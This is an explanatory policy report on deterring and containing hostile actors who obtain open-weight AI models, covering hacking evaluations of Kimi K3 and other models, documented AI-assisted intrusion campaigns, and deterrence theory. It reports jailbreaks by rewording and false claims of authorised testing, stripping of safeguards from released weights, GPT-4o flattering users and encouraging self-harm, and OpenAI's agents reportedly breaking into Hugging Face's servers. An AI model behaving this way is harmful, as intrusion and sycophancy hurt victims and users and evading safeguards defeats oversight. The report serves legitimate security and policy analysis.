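# Deterrence and containment of non-cooperating actors who obtain released AI models

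## Released models and the actors who will not join agreements

An AI developer can keep a finished model on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish it as a file that anyone can download. Publishing helps research and competition, and gives cheap software to people who could never have paid to train a model. It also lets hostile governments, hackers who work for states, criminal gangs and terrorists obtain the model. Some of them will never sign an agreement on its use, or will sign one and break it. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed countering them with threats of retaliation, sabotage and arrests, limits on computing power and further model releases, stronger defences, and international agreements.

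The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download it half an hour before its release, according to a Chinese newspaper report by 李 (2026), *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. In Moonshot's own tests, the model performed close to the best models that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI were then selling. The file takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to an estimate in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, which is far too large for an ordinary PC but manageable for an organisation with enough servers. Smaller models spread more widely. People download gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk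 Management*. Nobody has a list of who holds these files. Almost all of the holders are presumably harmless, and the problem is the few harmful ones, who already have their copies.

### What a developer gives up at release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a request. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Producing the weights is the expensive part, costing hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Running the trained model to get answers or actions, called inference, takes only the weights, some software and enough computing power. Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. A hospital might do this to make a model better at medical notes.

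The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests to those computers. Users of a released model, also known as an open-weight model, have the weights themselves. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

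The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from no outside access to weights, data and code that are freely available to everyone. For deterrence and containment, the most important boundary by far is the point at which the public can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most released models are not "open source" in the strict sense, because the developers keep back the training data and much of the code. Without these, other people cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run and alter it.

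Most plainly, a developer that releases a model loses the power to take it back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a released model that OpenAI cannot roll back. A website that hosts a released model can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated actor can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a correction on people who prefer the old file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests halting downloads to slow the spread and offering a safer replacement so that the harmful model goes out of date sooner.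 These remedies are partial, and neither is likely to hinder someone who wants the harmful version.

A closed developer can cut off all access to its models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. It was blunt, and it worked within about a day. A similar letter to Moonshot could have ended the company's own K3 service but would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

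The developer of a released model also stops seeing what people do with it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It had found, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It could do this only because the requests passed through its own systems. Someone who runs K3 on private servers has no account for Moonshot to ban. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence for its released Llama models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues note an allegation that Chinese military users ignored the ban.

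Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Filters that run alongside the model are trivial to disable, and the UK AI Security Institute calls the removal of trained-in refusals quick and cheap. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, under a common label for versions that no longer refuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capable team can strip a model once and repost it, so unskilled users only need to download the result. The framework has some authority on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes its own models' weights.

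Closed models are still not safe. Attackers get past their safeguards at a high rate, Bengio and colleagues report, and thieves could steal the weights and get the most capable models without any safeguards, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But when a closed model fails, its developer can at least notice, repair it and block users.

### Four groups of non-cooperating actors

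A non-cooperating actor is a government, group or person that obtains a model and will not join, or will not keep, agreements on its use. Anthropic's safety policy similarly describes the people the company worries about most as "not bound by a credible governance regime". Most companies are vaguer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with little explanation, and in several cases no description of an attacker at all. Most major developers of released models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had published no such policy.

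Zhang's remedy is to grade attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time, all of which measure what an attacker can do. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker wants and what it fears losing, and the actors fall into four groups based on these two factors.

Governments outside agreements want roughly what other governments want, which is to survive, be secure, and have weapons that deter others. Iran is the clearest recent case of refusal, though over nuclear material rather than AI. The US Director of National Intelligence told Congress in March 2026 that, before the American and Israeli attacks of that year, Iran still meant to rebuild its uranium enrichment and was keeping international inspectors out of key sites (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She described the regime after the attacks as intact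 but largely degraded. Governments have more to lose than any other actor, including territory, armed forces, trade and their own leaders, and they usually have the most money and patience.

A state that has not joined an agreement is a non-party to it, but is not necessarily hostile. No international consensus exists on released models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom notably did not sign.

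State-backed hackers work for a government or with its protection. According to Gabbard, they break into networks to collect intelligence, prepare for later disruption, and make money. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, part of which pays for its strategic weapons. RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five levels by operational capacity, and the leading state hacking services fill the top two. The second-lowest level is one competent person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. State-backed hackers often have little to fear because they live where foreign police cannot arrest them. Their sponsor has as much to lose as any government, but it can deny ordering the attacks.

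Criminal groups are the easiest actors to understand because they want money. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key, have moved towards faster and more numerous attacks, which Gabbard says are harder to detect and limit. Their resources vary widely. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a large ransomware gang, in the $1 million to $10 million bracket, while a sample profile in the same work describes five people with rented servers, between $50,000 and $1 million, and a plan that runs for a week at most. These groups can lose income, equipment and their liberty if someone can find them. A gang that expects a quick payoff also tends to drop a target that becomes too much work.

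Terrorists and lone actors want to kill, frighten or make a political point, and some expect to die doing it, so they are the hardest actors to deter with threats. Gabbard told Congress that al-Qaeda and ISIS are weaker than at their peaks and have turned from large, complex attacks to propaganda that inspires individuals. American police disrupted at least 15 Islamist plotters in the United States in 2025, about half of whom had been in online contact with Islamist terrorists. Terrorists usually have little money. Of forty plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. The main exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that spent about $69 million on its programme before releasing sarin nerve gas in 1995. Authorities may also have little warning. In a set of 272 American terrorism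 cases with usable dates, one in five went from first preparation to the end in under ten days.

An actor with a small budget may still know a lot. One of Zhang's sample profiles is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who has less than $1,000, access to a university laboratory and several months to spare. Such a person hardly needs a model to supply facts, but might want it as a planner or collaborator.

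The groups overlap, as North Korea's thieves show, and they can rely on each other. Tse and colleagues argue that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the very largest released models, since few others can run or fine-tune them. This holds for K3 on its day of release, but it is less reassuring about smaller models, or about a large one that someone with better equipment has already altered and is willing to share.

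### Punishment, denial and containment

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to penalize whoever commits it, as when drivers slow down because they fear a fine. The threat works only if the victim can identify the culprit confidently enough to act (attribution), and if the culprit has something to lose and believes the threat. Governments have plenty to lose, but their hackers benefit from doubt about who gave the orders. A lone attacker who expects to die may not care about punishment.

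Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good lock discourages bicycle theft. The defender does not need to know who the attackers are or what they fear, which is a great advantage when attackers are anonymous. The disadvantage is that the defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Denial can also protect people without deterring anyone, because a determined attacker may try anyway and fail.

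Containment limits how far a capability spreads or how much its holders can do with it. A pharmacy does this when it keeps a drug behind the counter and sells one packet per customer. Containment does not depend on the goodwill or fear of the people it restricts. Once a model is on thousands of computers, though, containing its spread has mostly failed, and only limits on its use remain.

### Models already released and models still to come

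People arguing about released models often confuse dealing with those who already hold a capable model with slowing the spread of more capable models that nobody has yet published. That K3 is already available is a fair objection to a plan for recalling it, but not to a rule about its successors. It is also a mistake to offer release rules as an answer to hackers who made their copies last summer.

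In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a newer model than K3 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A rule preventing that release would have kept K3.1 Pro from everyone outside the company, but it would not have affected existing copies of K3.

Once a model is released, its developer can do almost nothing about it. Tse and colleagues write that if a model proves too dangerous after release, the response has to shift to the wider world. The remaining options are to act against the actors themselves or the computing power they need, and to protect their likely targets. For future models, the developer still has every option, including some that are lost at release. For example, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that users cannot recover that knowledge from the model, although they may still supply the missing information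 themselves.

The political dispute is mostly about the later models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to prohibit open weights, on the grounds that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. An incident at Hugging Face supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company used released models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models mistook its work for an attack. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

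One common way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This measure is sensible for a single decision, but each released model raises the baseline for judging the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

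## What released models can do and how hostile actors use them

Hacking is the best-documented misuse of released models. Testers can safely measure a model's hacking ability on isolated computers, and real attacks leave traces on victims' networks. Biological misuse is harder to test safely and harder to observe in practice.

### Tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks, one on a web browser and one on a simulated company network.

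The browser task, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take over the computer. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the best released model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24.4%. K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

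The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

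The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-run company's. The model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders, no defensive software is running, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone directs it and gets it inside. The test doesn't show how K3 would do against a bank whose security staff monitor its network around the clock. One success in ten could still be enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of small firms and doesn't need to break into any particular one.

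The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers get the models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. The practical gap for an attacker choosing between K3 and the public version of a better closed model was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain why K3 does so well on general tests but much worse at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. This explanation fits the scores, but it depends on Kratsios being right.

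Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own servers and found it more dependable than earlier released models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified success by a released model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 had no verified success on a harder set that requires finding new flaws in real software.

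### How far released models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the capability lag between closed and released models is four to seven months. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It estimates the lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results to a released model and counting the months between their release dates.

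The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the released models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. According to 4o4-ai, a separate study that ranked tasks by how long they take human experts put an earlier Z.AI model 5.7 months behind.

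In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute warned that it could not use its estimate to predict how soon released models would repeat those jumps. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Anthropic compared the two models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier models GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. So about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, a released model had come close to it on both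 tests.

Closed models had also improved by then. According to Z.AI's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

The lag almost disappears when the task is finding flaws rather than exploiting difficult ones. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests flaw-finding. In November 2026 A Security, an Israeli company, planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications and had seven models search for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a released Chinese model, found the highest share, 93% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 per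 confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These prices exclude part of the work, and the comparison included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

The available figures for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November, come from Moonshot itself. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, better than K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A version trained with the hacking material that Moonshot removed for K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%. Neither score can be compared with K3's 32.2%, which came from a different test.

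### What hackers have done with them

In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, described how Chinese state-linked hackers were using DeepSeek's models. The firm had obtained scripts and logs that showed the groups using a model throughout their operations, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 thought that model was probably DeepSeek, but said it could not always identify the model used.

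TeamT5 also found that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. This is the closest thing to a measurement of added harm, but it is weak evidence because the groups may have hired more people or received new orders over the same period, and some of them also used American models.

Hackers preferred DeepSeek to the most capable model available. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said they chose it because it was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", and it was also cheap. The firm had not recorded any attacks using K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. A model's test scores are therefore a poor predictor of who will use it in its first months, though running costs tend to fall.

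A larger campaign began on 17 October. The American security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence firms, in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, and that a human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

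How much damage the group did is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told a trade publication that about 140 targets were compromised, a figure that includes intrusions it was only moderately confident had occurred. The obvious change was in speed, as ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40.

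The methods were mostly old. In one attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file of authentication keys that apparently hadn't been changed since. Google's investigators had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use the AI hacking framework ARTEX. They found that it relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. It also left its own name in files and accounts and generated hundreds of log entries by trial and error. Rohit Nambiar, one of the investigators, described the activity in Google's report as the work of unsophisticated attackers and "a warning shot", according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. He had seen no evidence of hacking without human involvement.

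The K3 test had no defenders, and an agent that makes so much noise would do worse on a monitored network. But if CrowdStrike's larger figure is even roughly right, many real organisations, some of them important, are not much better guarded than the simulation.

An attacker who reportedly used DeepSeek may not have downloaded a model, because DeepSeek sells online access to its models as well as publishing their weights. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists the tools as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". This leaves open whether the group ran its own copy or used the online service, where DeepSeek could have closed the group's account.

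Evidence about other actors is thinner. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the groups' targets between May and August included Argentine healthcare organisations and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. CrowdStrike could study them because all four had left their servers open to the internet. The Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups had less technical skill but still got into several targets. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told the news site Axios that users of Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. He added that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had come across were not very good.

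CrowdStrike has also reported that a North Korean group, Famous Chollima, used AI to improve its fake identities, according to SecurityBrief Asia, which does not name the model. None of these cases involves Iranian hackers or terrorists, but they could be using released models undetected, since TeamT5 watches Chinese groups in particular and CrowdStrike found its four groups because they were careless.

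US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not name the models or the attacks. A joint report by US House committees, published that month by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warns of growing risks as Chinese models improve, but most of its findings concern American businesses' dependence on them.

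On 4 December the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the report is correct, this is the most serious case so far. ARTEX can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the case is not yet evidence about released models.

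### Attackers who used closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. The hackers told the model it was taking part in legitimate security testing. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic attributed the attacks "with high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy called this "unfounded speculation".

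A much less capable attacker managed something similar. In June 2026 the research group OALABS described a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OALABS had received a copy of his working files from a server he had hacked and was using to launch attacks. He had also edited his CV there, which revealed his full name. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that he often typed only vague requests and let Claude look for weaknesses, write the exploits and collect the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times. Each time he got his answer by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission.

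Uren argues that the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a released model that runs on local hardware, and that governments should focus on better security instead of stronger safeguards. Uren describes no attempt to repeat the attacks with Qwen, so the first claim is a judgement. The argument about safeguards is persuasive for ordinary hacking, where a criminal and a hired tester make the same requests with different intentions. It is weaker for the most capable models, because Anthropic protected Mythos Preview by not selling it to the public rather than by relying on refusals.

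### How much harm released models add

The known cases don't show that any break-in required a released model. State hackers and an amateur both got the help they needed from closed models, and the four groups that CrowdStrike studied mainly used Claude even though DeepSeek was available to them. For people attacking poorly protected organisations in 2026, released models were a substitute for closed models they could already use.

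They were a very cheap substitute, though. UK AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At UK AISI's rates, that would cost roughly $1,200 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek, although the group's actual bill would depend on which version of the model it used and how. A spy agency can afford either, but the difference matters more to a gang attacking hundreds of firms in the hope that a few will pay.

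Developers of closed models can block users, but this helped in only one of two cases. Anthropic shut down the accounts behind the 2025 campaign, warned the victims and passed information to the authorities. In Addis Ababa, the companies' systems flagged ten violations, but the man carried on.

The harm from released models is hard to count because privately run copies leave no provider records. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, so cases involving closed models are more likely to become public. Cases involving released models become public when attackers leave a server open or investigators obtain their files. Victims' records help little. In attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky described in November, the model ran on the attackers' server and the victims' machines received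 only its commands, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that researchers who investigated an AI-run campaign against Taiwan never identified the model used.

The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and careless attackers are overrepresented among them. A disciplined group running its own copy of GLM-5.3 could be missing from the record. Nobody can tell from the published cases whether there are many such groups or none.

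## Deterring attacks by threatening retaliation

Hackers who leave no trace are hard to count and hard to punish. Even so, governments have responded to state-backed hacking with indictments, sanctions and public blame for more than a decade, and some officials now want explicit threats of retaliation for attacks that use AI. An advantage of threats is that they can still deter attacks after a model's weights are public, because they influence the person who holds the model.

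### When a threat outweighs the gain

Suppose a gang is considering an attack. Its chance of success is q, and success would bring it a gain of B. The chance that someone identifies and punishes it is p, and the punishment would cost it C. A gang that weighs these things will refrain when

p × C > q × B

To deter an attack, the expected punishment must exceed the expected gain. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, give much the same rule for terrorists and their supporters.

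Suppose the gang hopes to make $10 million and has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, so its expected gain is $3 million. If its chance of being punished is p = 0.05, the punishment must cost it more than $60 million to deter it. A model that doubles the gang's chance of success raises that threshold to $120 million. If running the model privately also halves the chance of getting caught, the threshold rises to $240 million.

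| Situation | q | p | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.3 | 0.05 | $60 million |
| A model doubles the chance of success | 0.6 | 0.05 | $120 million |
| A private copy also halves the chance of punishment | 0.6 | 0.025 | $240 million |
| Better defences then cut the chance of success | 0.1 | 0.025 | $40 million |

These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects mainly because attackers could not gather enough experts, and that AI relieves this shortage. That would raise q, and probably B, since the same people could attack more targets.

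The formula leaves out the cost of mounting the attack, though that cost matters less and less when a cheap released model can do much of the work. It also uses the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. A gang that thinks it is untraceable will go ahead even if the police are close to catching it. It is also hard to put a dollar value on a prison sentence, and harder still on a political cause.

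Two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder, worked out much of the theory in the 1960s with nuclear war in mind. Schelling stressed that a threat works only if it is credible, and later defined deterrence as "to prevent from action by fear of consequences". Snyder distinguished punishment, which works through p and C in the formula, from denial, which works through q. He also thought an aggressor might hold back because it had been promised a reward or feared losing moral standing with other countries.

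Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, applied these ideas to hacking in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent any use of the weapons, whereas hacking is more like ordinary crime, which governments find worth deterring even though they can't prevent all of it. By that standard, a threat is useful even if it stops only some attackers.

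Threatening retaliation can deter attackers only if they can be identified, have something to lose and have heard the threat, and if a government is willing to carry it out. The missing conditions differ between governments, state-backed hackers, criminals and terrorists.

### Identifying the attacker

Investigators usually begin with the victim's network. They collect the addresses the intruder connected from, any programs left behind, and a record of what the intruder did, in order. They trace the connection back from server to server, though each extra server takes time and adds doubt. They also compare the intruder's methods with those of known groups. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and informants' reports. Even then, finding the right computer does not show who ordered the attack, and a clever attacker can hire intermediaries or plant clues that point to another country.

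Early guesses about who carried out an attack can be badly wrong. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. In 2015 the US Justice Department identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Nye points out that attribution has to satisfy several audiences. A government wants high confidence before it retaliates, partly because a third party might be trying to trick it into a fight. The attacker knows what it did but not how much the investigators know, and that uncertainty is useful to the defender. The public may want evidence that the government would rather keep secret. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, American officials blamed North Korea without fully explaining how they knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. The doubts faded after a leak suggested that the United States had access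 to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source.

Victims have one fewer way to identify an attacker who runs a model locally. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence linking an AI agent to its operator is split between the victim, who sees what the agent does, and the company supplying the model, which may know whose agent it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the link to OpenAI was found only when the two companies' investigations connected. The paper proposes a protocol through which a victim could ask the responsible company to trace an agent. This would not work against an attacker running a downloaded model on private computers, because there would be no such company to ask.

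AI agents may also make it harder for investigators to tell groups apart by their habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had a single AI model imitate five well-known state-backed groups in 20 experiments on practice networks. The early stages of the attacks looked the same whichever group the model was imitating. In the ten experiments where it got furthest, 55% to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating. An attacker could therefore try to frame another hacking group without much specialist skill.

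These experiments justify caution about attributing attacks by technique, but not giving up on attribution. All 20 used one closed model, and several of the researchers work for a company that supplies AI security tools. The imitations lacked the groups' custom malware. Matching a public list of techniques is also weaker evidence than an intercepted order or a payment.

Those other kinds of evidence are still available when the model runs locally. The man in Addis Ababa gave himself away by editing his CV on a hacked server, and TeamT5 linked DeepSeek-assisted attacks to particular Chinese groups from their scripts and logs. Anyone who rents servers to run a large model also has to deal with the company that owns them. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The Trump administration dropped the idea from its 2026 strategy,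 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). That leaves investigators with less information than they might have had.

The effect on p therefore varies a lot between actors. Governments have trouble hiding a major attack from other governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that the United States generally identifies who carried out major cyber operations, but finds it harder to produce proof that convinces the public. That difficulty benefits state-backed hackers and their sponsors. Criminals have to turn stolen data or cryptocurrency into spendable money, which creates a trail. Terrorist organisations often want the credit, while a lone actor may be unknown until after the attack.

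Biological attacks could be even harder to trace. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry about weapons whose effects appear long after their release, and about AI-generated disinformation that hides the culprit.

A victim can punish an attacker without identifying them by publishing the attacker's code, so that software companies fix the flaw it uses. Nye notes that this harms an attacker who relied on an expensive, previously unknown flaw. Unfortunately, AI is making such flaws easier to find, and losing an exploit matters much less to an attacker if a model can help write another. In May 2026 Google discovered that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and were planning to use it on a large scale, according to The Telegraph India's *Five Eyes rings AI cyber war alarm*. Google did not believe they had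 used its own model, Gemini.

### Making the threat heard and believed

The United States declared in 2011 that it might answer a cyberattack with diplomatic, informational, military or economic measures, so hostile governments can have little doubt that retaliation is possible. But people within the same government may interpret that threat differently. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different views of an acceptable risk, and it is usually people like the Guards who direct the hackers.

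Criminals probably learn more from what happens to other criminals than from national strategies. A lone actor who plans an attack in a week may never hear about a new policy.

With governments, the harder problem is getting them to believe the threat. Trager and Zagorcheva write that the country making a threat must, over the long run, be no worse off for carrying it out than for doing nothing. Retaliation for hacking often fails to meet that condition. Almost nobody would believe a threat to bomb a country over a stolen database. The Cipher Brief's *Deterrence Is Not Enough in the Age of Synthetic Asymmetry* gives the example of ransomware that shuts down a pipeline, where the victim's government has to decide whether the attack is an act of war or a crime. The attack costs almost nothing to launch, while a proportionate military response could cost billions.

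States can respond to an attack in many ways short of bombing. Martin Libicki, a researcher whom Nye cites, ranked the possible responses from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber and physical force to nuclear weapons. Threats of milder responses are more believable, but those responses hurt less. This helps explain a pattern that another scholar, Jon Lindsay, noticed: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". States have mostly avoided cyberattacks that resemble acts of war, but they regularly steal secrets and disrupt companies.

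To be deterred, an attacker also has to believe that holding back will spare it the punishment. If a government expects to remain under sanctions whatever it does, threatening more of them gives it little reason to change. Kaja Ciglic, who works on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *AI is speeding up nation-state cyber programs* (2026) that penalties for persistent hacking should ideally be conditional and reversible, so that the pressure rises or falls with the other side's behaviour. This sensible approach requires politicians to lift sanctions on an unpopular government when it behaves better.

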